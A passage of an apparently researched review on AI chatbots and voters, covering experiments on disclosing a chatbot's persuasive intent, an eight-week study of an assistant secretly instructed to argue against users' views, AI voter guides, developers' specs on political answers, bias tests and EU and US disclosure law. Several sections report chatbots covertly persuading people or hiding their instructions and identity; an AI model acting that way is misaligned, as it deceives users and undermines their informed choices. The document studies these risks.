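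The evidence from conversations is mixed when people don't already know whether they are talking to an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a chatbot about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when the chatbot was labelled as an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. The study excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group, although those excluded had started with similar beliefs. By contrast, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no meaningful difference between AI and human labels for conspiracy theories in general. Identity disclosure may therefore matter when a campaign's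 chatbot texts voters who might take it for a volunteer, but it adds nothing for someone who has opened ChatGPT and already knows it is an AI.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

People in the intent disclosure group had to spend at least ten seconds on a card that read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said that they included hiding its goal. Compared with the AI label alone, the card reduced the shift in opinion by 6.8 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4. People who saw it wrote slightly more messages than the control group and reported arguing back more in their heads, but not feeling angrier.

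Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also report that the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 issues. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average. More convincingly, the effect was similar for the more persuadable and less persuadable halves of the issues.

Some of the 6.8 points may reflect what people were willing to report, since someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded. On the other hand, the researchers presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even the control group had a hint of its purpose. Disclosing intent might make a bigger difference to users who assume their adviser is neutral.

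People who saw the disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties. An organisation that steers voters therefore has a reason to hide its instructions or describe them in harmless terms, and users would have no way to check the description.

### A general warning or the chatbot's motive?

The card combined a warning, a goal and a set of instructions, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. In September 2026, Orchinik and Rand separated some of these in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Their general warning said that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present one side of an issue, but it didn't say that this chatbot would do so. A specific warning added that the AI had been instructed to persuade the participant, and in which direction.

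In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, with or without the general warning. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 after seeing the general warning, both warnings or neither. There, the general warning alone reduced the shift in opinion by 3.2 points, and the two warnings together reduced it by 3.5. The difference between these reductions was far from statistically significant, but both estimates have margins of error of more than three points, so knowing the motive could still reduce the shift further.

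Orchinik and Rand combine both studies and conclude that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, but that figure is less certain than it seems. The combined reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two averages weight the studies differently, so a quarter isn't a corrected estimate, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the method. The 8.4-point shift may also overstate persuasion, because the chatbot nearly always argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate when people answer again.

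Disclosure did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, that had been told to promote a randomly chosen fifth of the books. Without disclosure, 61.2% picked a promoted book, compared with 55.5% when they were warned beforehand and each promoted book was labeled "Sponsored". The difference wasn't statistically significant, and even allowing for its margin of error of about 7 points, disclosure didn't come close to halving the chatbot's influence.

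People choosing a book usually have no opinion to defend, but people discussing housing policy often do. If that explains the difference, intent disclosure may protect voters least in races they know little about. Mia Taylor probably had few opinions to defend in many of her local races.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these experiments ensured that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot can argue its case only if the subject comes up naturally. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom assistant running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, one group's assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic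 income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it came up. The instruction stayed in place from early August to late September 2026. Another group used an unmodified assistant and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and 21 votes in 100 respectively. (The first figure could be zero.)

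One reason is that the assistant rarely had an opportunity to argue for basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. This is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did get the argument. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 when the persuasion was open, so they couldn't supply the many facts that make chatbots persuasive.

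The covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing them.

The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly convert millions of people who use its chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. It says less about people who ask for voting advice, because they provide the opening themselves. In Van Green's October survey, about 3% of US adults wanted such advice. If all of them had a conversation as persuasive as the open one, the shift among all adults would be

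0.03 × 21 = 0.63 percentage points.

The real effect would almost certainly be smaller. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because opinions on it should be easy to change, and no single company controls every chatbot. Still, even a shift of this size could decide a close race, and all of it would come from people who had asked for help.

### When nobody has told the assistant to persuade

When a campaign has written an AI assistant's instructions, a notice can disclose the intent to persuade. But an ordinary assistant may favor one side because of its training or sources, with no instruction to disclose. A notice that "this assistant has not been instructed to persuade you" would then be true, but could make users less careful with a slanted answer.

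The best available test suggests that a model's political lean has little effect in a short conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured which side each model favoured on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans discussed proposals on these topics with the models for three minutes at a time. The updated experiment includes Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models not told to take a side moved people by −0.2 percentage points, effectively zero. Telling a model to argue for a side added 10.6 points.

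The result rules out any effect that the researchers had decided in advance was large enough to matter. But they measured each model's lean by asking it to vote or answer surveys in the role of a voter or politician, and a model that picks a side in that role may still present both sides in a chat. When Aldahoul and colleagues put real users' political questions to several models, AI judges classified between 64% and 81% of the answers as neutral. So the experiment shows that a lean measured this way doesn't necessarily reach the user, but not that a slanted answer is harmless when a user has asked which candidate to choose.

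### Warnings can also protect false beliefs

A warning that makes people resist a chatbot helps only if the chatbot is misleading them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that was trying to correct mistakes. In December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view and was instructed not to invent evidence.

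Without a warning, people's agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 when a notice said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and by 0.86 when the notice also described political donations or statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The stronger warning made the correction 28% smaller. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 22.1% gave it up completely with the stronger warning, compared with 34.4% without a warning. The stronger warning also slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally, while the warnings in Orchinik and Rand's studies did not significantly lower it.

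The researchers told Democrats that the chatbot leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, using only real facts and photographs but choosing different ones for each party. A disclosure can therefore mislead through selection, just as a list of accurate citations can. A politician who wanted supporters to ignore a chatbot's fact-checks could write such a disclosure.

A milder notice left the correction almost unchanged. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), quotes the notice, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts and described them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". It may have had so little effect because it mentioned bias but no intention to persuade. If so, it would probably do little against a manipulative chatbot either.

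The COVID-19 experiment points to the same drawback. People who saw the accurate AI label kept more of their confidence in a conspiracy theory than people who thought they were talking to a human.

Warnings can reduce users' errors when the AI is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that, in a medical setting, people followed fewer incorrect suggestions when told the AI's risk of error instead of its accuracy. The political experiments show that some warnings make people harder to persuade. But none of them gave the same warning to users of an accurate chatbot and users of a misleading one, so they don't show whether any of the warnings makes people better at telling when they should be persuaded.

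## What happened when voters were given AI advice tools?

Most of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Researchers have also built tools meant to inform voters, many of them modelled on voting advice applications, which are much older than language models.

### How a voting advice application works

The Dutch StemWijzer began in 1989 as a paper test for high school students, and a digital version followed in 1994. Users respond to about 30 political statements, and the tool shows how closely each party agrees with them. According to van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht (2026), in *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications*, people used it 9.1 million times before the 2023 Dutch election, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat 26 million times before the 2025 election. (Some people used them more than once.)

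Suppose a tool has five statements, and a voter doesn't understand the last two.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rent increases | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Make buses free | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Build a new car park | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Give all enforcement officers bodycams | ? | Neither | Agree |
| Make referendums binding | ? | Neither | Disagree |

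If the voter skips the last two, the tool leaves them out, so Party B matches 3 of 3 answers (100%) and Party A matches 2 of 3 (67%). If the voter instead answers "neither agree nor disagree" to both, the tool counts this as a position. Party A then matches 4 of 5 (80%) and Party B 3 of 5 (60%), so the voter gets the opposite advice.

*In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) explains that StemWijzer distinguishes skipped answers from neutral ones, but many users treat the two as interchangeable. The paper cites a study in which users thought aloud. They had trouble with about one statement in five and rarely looked anything up. Some didn't know what a term such as VAT meant, some didn't know the current rate, and others didn't know why anyone would want to change it.

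These misunderstandings matter because the advice affects votes. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies with over 70,000 users, which found that voting advice applications raised turnout, influenced vote choice and modestly increased knowledge. The choice and wording of the statements can also change the results, according to *A Global Voting Advice Application for the US Election*.

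### What counts as neutral background information?

Adding explanations to the tool is an obvious remedy, but someone has to write them. Van Veggel and colleagues held 20 interviews about this in two Dutch municipalities between December 2024 and January 2025. The interviewees were local politicians from 18 party groups and the two municipal registrars. Politicians are good at spotting wording that would help a rival, but these interviews don't show what voters want.

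In 15 interviews, people said that general definitions of terms were often inadequate and should be adapted to the municipality. In 13, they liked the idea of summarising the arguments for and against each statement without naming parties. In 16, they wanted these arguments to come from the parties, and in five, from independent experts.

They disagreed about how to choose the arguments. Listing the arguments parties mention most often is a simple rule, but some objected that it would always leave out the more extreme parties. About half wanted to include emotional arguments, such as feeling unsafe in a neighbourhood with little recorded crime. The other half thought these could hurt some groups or reveal which party was speaking.

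Interviewees also thought small layout details could steer users. One noticed that an example with three arguments on each side had four lines of text for one side and three for the other. Another worried that users who saw party positions next to a statement would copy the party they already supported, although participants in 14 interviews favoured putting them there. A popular compromise was to show an equal number of arguments for each side at first and let users open the full list. But a few interviewees pointed out that an equal number can also mislead if one side has much better arguments.

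In 16 of the 20 interviews, people opposed letting a language model write the explanations freely. They were more open to a model that could draw only on a chosen collection of documents, and people in 13 interviews stressed that answers should come with sources. One interviewee suggested showing the relevant passages from party programmes, and another suggested links for those who wanted them.

The politicians' interests probably influenced some of these answers. In 13 interviews, they insisted that parties should write their own positions instead of having AI find them in party programmes. One liked showing the positions next to each statement because it gave parties a chance to "campaign a little". Van Veggel and colleagues note that parties' stated positions sometimes differ from how they voted. In those cases, a link to a party's own text would be a poor source for what the party does,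 even if it accurately gives the party's stated position.

### Scripted chatbots and clickable explanations

Kamoen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot was a good way to deliver such explanations. Their chatbot appeared beside a copy of StemWijzer and had buttons for the meaning of a term, the current situation, and the arguments for and against. Users could also type questions, which software recognised and answered with text a person had written in advance.

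The first two experiments, before the 2023 Dutch election, compared the chatbot with a plain tool that had no explanations. One involved 93 students, and the other involved 144 people whom the researchers approached in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops. Only the third, with 159 people before the 2024 European election, compared the chatbot with a tool that gave the same explanations through ordinary buttons.

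Students who used the chatbot rated their own knowledge higher than students who used the plain tool did (4.68 compared with 4.12 out of 7), but the two groups scored about the same on a seven-question test of facts (3.11 compared with 3.02). The pattern was the same in the second experiment. This resembles Rafael Batista's worry that people become more confident without learning much, although such small samples could easily have missed a modest gain in knowledge. The chatbot also reduced the share of skipped and neutral answers among students from 18.8% to 13.6%, which should make the matches more meaningful.

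In the third experiment, the chatbot and the buttons had similar results for knowledge, ratings and neutral answers. Kamoen and colleagues conclude that the information matters more than how people get it. That is plausible, but 159 people are too few to show that the two formats are equally good, and the experiment had no group without explanations.

People opened more explanations with ordinary buttons than with the chatbot. For example, they looked at the arguments for and against in about 18% to 22% of cases with buttons, compared with 6% to 12% with the chatbot. The chatbot also let people type their own questions, which buttons can't do, but it answered only 48.1% of them correctly in the first experiment and 27.5% in the third. A language model can handle far more questions, but nobody has checked its answers beforehand.

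### A German chatbot without sources

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* describes a chatbot that 331 people in Germany tried before the 2024 European election. The chatbot used GPT-4o with no added documents. It invited questions about the election, then asked users to choose parties and topics, showed them ten statements, and ranked the parties. Only 39% responded to all ten statements, and the median session lasted about ten minutes.

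Users tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better and felt more motivated to vote, with a median of 5 out of 7 for both. There was no comparison group, so reading a leaflet for ten minutes might have had the same effect. Users also weren't tested on what they had learned.

About 56% of participants gave the chatbot at least 6 out of 7 for presenting different perspectives accurately, and only 11.5% thought it portrayed some parties more positively than others. But 23.6% of participants favoured the Greens, who won 11.9% of the vote, and 6.9% favoured the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), who won 30.0%. The further right people placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, the more bias they saw, with the odds rising by 32% per point. A sample that matched the electorate would probably have rated the chatbot as less fair.

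### Three experiments with unaffiliated young Americans

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, led three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who didn't identify with a party. The largest had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 US election. Macdonald (2026) describes the experiments in an article for the university.

Users told the chatbot which issues they cared about, and it explained where the parties stood. It used retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that the system first found relevant passages in party platforms, speeches and voter guides, and the model then wrote its answer from them.

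Users' knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and by about 4 points on others. Party preference and voting intention hardly changed. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an earlier report on the experiments, likewise found weaker effects on how people rated the parties.

Sevi suggests that polarised politics may have put these voters off both parties. Sevi also says the findings show that "issues do matter", but the results fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, because people learned where the parties stood on their favourite issues and mostly kept their existing preferences.

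### A guide grounded in Ballotpedia

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide that drew on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan website about US elections. The guide's builders tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred, which is a harder test than comparing the guide with no source at all.

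*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that people who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. They also felt more positive about the other party's supporters.

Of all the results in these studies, the one for candidates comes closest to measuring whether advice suits the person who gets it. Mia Taylor would have wanted to know this about her vote for Bass. But a measure based only on policy would count a vote as a worse match even if the voter had good reasons to prefer a more honest or experienced candidate.

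### BallotBot and the official voter guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2025) tested a chatbot of the same name on three California ballot measures from November 2024, about the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o mini and took its information from the state's official 144-page voter guide. The researchers randomly assigned 1,463 Californians either BallotBot or a web version of the guide's section on one measure.

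Participants then answered five questions about the measure with the tool available and earned 20 cents for each right answer. The answers to basic questions were on the first page or two, while in-depth questions required further reading.

| | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
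| Overconfidence on in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Questions answered correctly a week later, without the tool | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| Time spent on a question of their own | 25 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Found an answer to their own question | 73.4% | 73.5% |

(The BallotBot column adds the estimated effects to the guide group's averages.)

BallotBot cut errors on in-depth questions by more than half. But about a third of the messages people sent it were copied-and-pasted quiz questions, so the score partly measures how well a chatbot looks things up. The advantage was gone a week later, when everyone had to answer from memory.

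Ash and colleagues also conclude that BallotBot made people better at judging their own answers, because fewer were highly certain of a wrong one. This overconfidence fell by 55%, about as much as errors did (56%), so users may just have had fewer wrong answers to be confident about.

The researchers treat the extra time people spent on their own questions as a sign of engagement. It could also mean that getting an answer took longer, since people were no more likely to find one. BallotBot users were also more likely to click through to another ballot measure (11.6%, compared with 6.8% of those with the guide), which is better evidence of curiosity.

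BallotBot had no clear effect on turnout. Among people who voted, it raised support for the three measures by an estimated 1, 9 and 9 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the margins of error were 11 to 13 points, so the experiment can't rule out a 20-point increase in support for rent control. This matters because the official guide prints both sides' arguments in full, while a chatbot selects which ones to mention in a reply of about 100 words.

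### Chatbots compared with web search

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ordinary chatbots instead of a tool built for voters. It first surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the time of the 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote.

The institute then recruited 2,858 people for a series of experiments on immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants rated true and false claims about all four topics, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell. These changes were almost exactly the same size with both tools, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

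That last result is compatible with the experiments in which persuasive chatbots changed opinions, because a test of facts may not show whether the facts were selected to favor one side.

### How the results compare

How much people learned from the tools depended on what the comparison group used. People using BallotBot learned more about details deep in a long document than people given the document itself, but no more about facts near the top. People using ordinary chatbots learned no more than those using a search engine. This suggests that the tools mainly save people the work of finding information, and help most when the alternative is a long or badly organised source.

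How people use a tool seems to matter too. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 political conversations with a chatbot that had a set of news articles and instructions to guide people towards answers without giving them. When the chatbot explained more, people became more confident, and part of that increase was unrelated to how much they reflected. They learned more only to the extent that their own messages showed signs that they were thinking the issue through. These are correlations, but they suggest another way that people's confidence could grow more than their knowledge.

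The evidence on turnout is weaker than the evidence on intentions to vote. Users of the German chatbot and the Ballotpedia guide said they were more likely to vote. In the BallotBot study, people reported after the election whether they had voted, and the study found no difference. However, 85% of the guide group had voted on their measure, which left little room for an increase.

The language-model tools also seem to change votes less than older voting advice applications do, possibly because StemWijzer ends with a ranked list of parties, while BallotBot and Sevi's chatbot mainly provide information. The Ballotpedia guide, which helped people choose candidates closer to their views, is a partial exception.

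### Did showing the sources make a difference?

None of these studies can answer this. To find out, researchers would need to give two groups the same tool with the same answers and show the sources to only one of them. Kim and colleagues did this for factual questions, but the studies of voting tools all changed something else:

- The German chatbot had no references and no comparison group. The interviewees' wish for references is evidence of demand but not of any benefit.
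- BallotBot and the web guide used the same source, so their results differ because of the format.
- The Ballotpedia guide differed from people's usual sources in its content, its format and its nonpartisan label.
- AISI compared chatbots with search engines. Search results put links in front of the user, but they also require more reading and more choices.

Using good sources is also different from showing them. A chatbot that writes from an official guide may give better answers even if users never see a link. The high trust in the Ballotpedia guide could come from the quality of its answers, Ballotpedia's reputation, or a polite and confident tone. A company that added Ballotpedia links to an ordinary chatbot couldn't assume its answers would deserve the same trust.

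### Wrong positions

The Dutch data protection authority says chatbots misstate what parties stand for. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) quotes the authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier: "as a voting aid, they consistently fail". Audits of general chatbots have also found frequent errors in their answers about elections.

Yamil Velez, who helped build Sevi's chatbot, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally rely on a curated and verified database instead of the whole internet. A limited database also makes it easier for a tool to report that it has no answer. BallotBot failed to answer about 11% of messages, often because it had found nothing relevant in the guide, and it told users the information wasn't available.

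*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) examines Wahl.Chat, which promised German voters "neutral answers based on the parties' election programs" but also used Perplexity to add context from the web. Users who took the promise literally might have trusted a web summary as much as a party programme.

### Hidden influence and who runs the tool

Verdier also warns that chatbots may steer voters without their noticing. Simpler tools may do the same, because someone who sees only "Party A, 80%" can't tell whether the score was calculated honestly. One of the Dutch politicians feared that a hacker could make the same party rank first for everyone.

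Sevi replies that "we don't persuade at all" and that the chatbot is neutral by design. The small effects on party preference support this, as does Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that models hardly changed opinions when they weren't told to take a side. But a small average effect could still include steering in opposite directions on different issues, and a chatbot meant to be neutral may still select facts unfairly.

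Voters also have to trust whoever runs the tool. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat comes from a government agency for civic education, and Dutch parties help select StemWijzer's statements. In the US, the team behind the Ballotpedia guide plans to test an AI assistant from VoteMate, a nonprofit, and compare it with general chatbots for accuracy and neutrality. The team includes VoteMate's chief executive and a Ballotpedia director, so the test won't be an independent audit. It can still be rigorous, and the researchers registered the plan for their first experiment in advance.

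Supporters of these tools argue that the risks are worth taking because chatbots could reach people whom voting advice applications miss. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* points out that existing tools attract more educated and politically interested voters. Results from BallotBot give the argument some support. Among people without a college education who had seen their quiz score, those with BallotBot asked for 12 cents less to answer another question than those with the guide, which suggests they found answering easier. This difference did not appear among people who hadn't seen their score.

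The trials don't show that such voters would seek out a chatbot. Of the people who tried the German chatbot, 88% had already used Wahl-O-Mat, compared with an estimated 37% of German voters. BallotBot's users received a reminder and a link to return to it during the following week, but only about 14% did, much the same as for the official guide.

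## What do developers' rules and the law require to be disclosed?

Voters who ask ChatGPT or Claude about an election, instead of using a tool built for that purpose, get the disclosure the developer has chosen to provide, plus the little that the law requires. The developers' rules are voluntary, but they cover political answers in much more detail than any of the laws do.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

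OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, in August and October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the August changes, including a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on questions with false or unsupported premises. That guidance could help a voter who asks why a candidate supported a bill that the candidate actually opposed.

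The October version keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. It should also be truthful about its uncertainty. A new subsection covers how the model should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. These rules could conflict. If a voter's earlier chats suggest she is progressive, a model that uses them to choose voter guides may be respecting her preferences or telling her what she wants to hear.

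In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version of the spec similar to an earlier one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had detailed rules for political answers, though the wording may have changed since. On moral questions, it told the model to give relevant context without taking a stance. On topics with several perspectives, the model was supposed to present the strongest arguments for each position, "providing citations when appropriate". The Spec didn't explain when citations were appropriate or require a cited page to support the claim next to it.

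It also told the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested instead gave both sides equal space. The two parts of the rule can conflict. If most voters in a city favour rent control and most economists don't, going by acceptance among voters would give the case for rent control more space than going by expert opinion would. A user who sees only the finished answer can't tell which part the model followed.

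The 2025 version said that users and developers wouldn't see the model's reasoning trace, "except potentially in summarized form". OpenAI's reasons were that the trace may contain content that breaks its rules and that showing it could help competitors.

### What a developer can hide from users

OpenAI's Model Spec gives companies that build products on its models a lot of freedom. The 2025 version banned the model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. But in one example, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should comply, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know about the instruction.

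In another example, a company names its chatbot Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The Spec warned that misleading people in this way may break OpenAI's usage policies, but left enforcement to those policies instead of telling the model to refuse.

A landlords' association could therefore build a chatbot that argues against rent control without telling voters about its instructions. The rules were stricter for ChatGPT itself, where the model could not let outside customization introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI also promised to be transparent with users of its own consumer products about the important rules behind its models' behavior. It encouraged other companies to do the same but didn't require it.

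### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and describes it as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. In a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says that Claude should lean towards balanced information on political questions and generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions". Mia Taylor had asked for an opinion, so this rule alone doesn't explain why Claude refused at first. Anthropic also wants Claude to be open about its confidence, and wants its reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what really led to the answer. Users who see only a summary of the reasoning can't check whether it is faithful.

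Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic had added political guidelines to Claude's system prompt, instructing it to use neutral terms, avoid persuasive rhetoric and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test". Passing this test means describing a view so well that people who hold it would accept the description as their own.

xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. A version from July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that subjective views in the media are biased. The second instruction could change which articles Grok trusts, but a voter who sees only the links wouldn't know about it.

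These documents do not guarantee that models will follow them. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution Anthropic had at the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions. The models and both documents have changed since, so the exact scores are out of date.

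### How the companies test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions of the question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then grades the answers from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looks for five faults:

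- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- echoing and amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were less objective in response to strongly charged liberal questions than to strongly charged conservative ones.

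OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. In Zu's data, about 3.9% of conversations were political, and in the largest collection, 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and voting. This suggests that roughly 0.19% of all conversations are about elections. If all the biased responses were about elections, as many as 0.01 ÷ 0.19, or about 5%, of election answers could be biased. The true share is probably much lower, since some of the bias must be in answers on other political topics, but OpenAI's figure can't confirm this.

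Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help for opposite political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

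Stray and colleagues criticise the tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as proprietary, unclear about their methods and lacking rigorous definitions of terms such as "bias" and "neutral". The complaint about secrecy applies more to OpenAI, which published only a simplified version of its grading instructions, than to Anthropic, which released its method for others to use.

The lack of human ratings, which Stray and colleagues also criticise, is a more serious problem for both companies. An AI grader that applies the developer's idea of neutrality may give high scores to answers that many users would find slanted. In PARETO, liberals liked Claude Opus 4.6's default answers better than conservatives did. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's scores, because PARETO tested a newer model on different questions, but a model can score well with an AI grader and still please one side more than the other.

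Neither OpenAI's test nor Anthropic's scores sourcing. OpenAI left out web search because separate systems find and select the sources. Anthropic's test doesn't check whether a cited page exists or supports the claim next to it. A chatbot could therefore do well on both tests and still cite a partisan site made to look like local news.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, a chatbot's provider must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, but the law doesn't prescribe a particular interface. The Act makes an exception when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person, which may cover someone who opens ChatGPT on purpose.

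The duty to identify a chatbot as an AI doesn't require the provider to say where an answer came from, how the system reached it, how certain it is, or what instructions the system has. Another part of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Researchers can use it to learn what kinds of material a model was trained on, but it doesn't identify the documents behind an answer a voter receives.

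EU law requires much more disclosure for political advertising. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/900, a political advertisement must be identified as one and must name its sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to target or deliver it, viewers must also be told the main criteria and the logic used to select them. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots.

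If a landlords' association in an EU country buys an online advertisement against a rent control measure, voters will learn who paid for it. For a chatbot the association builds to make the same case, Article 50 requires only that voters know it is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, that kind of notice made no meaningful difference to persuasion, while disclosing the chatbot's goal and instructions roughly halved persuasion.

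They suggest modelling chatbot rules on the advertising regulation and making disclosures of intent binding and open to audit, because an organisation could otherwise misreport its purpose. A sponsor's name alone would be less informative for a chatbot than for an advertisement. Everyone can read an advertisement's text, but a chatbot can give each voter a different argument, so its instructions may be the only common record of what it was meant to do.

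### What the US government asks of its suppliers

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the AI models that federal agencies buy. Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* says the order demands "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". Truth seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

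Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documentation. The order tells the government to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal purchasing, issued guidance in December 2025 telling agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, resources that help people use the product, and a way for users to report problems. Agencies that need more can ask about system prompts and tests for bias.

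These disclosures go to the agency that buys the model. A voter who uses the public version benefits only if the company publishes the same documents, and most end users don't know that model cards and system cards exist.

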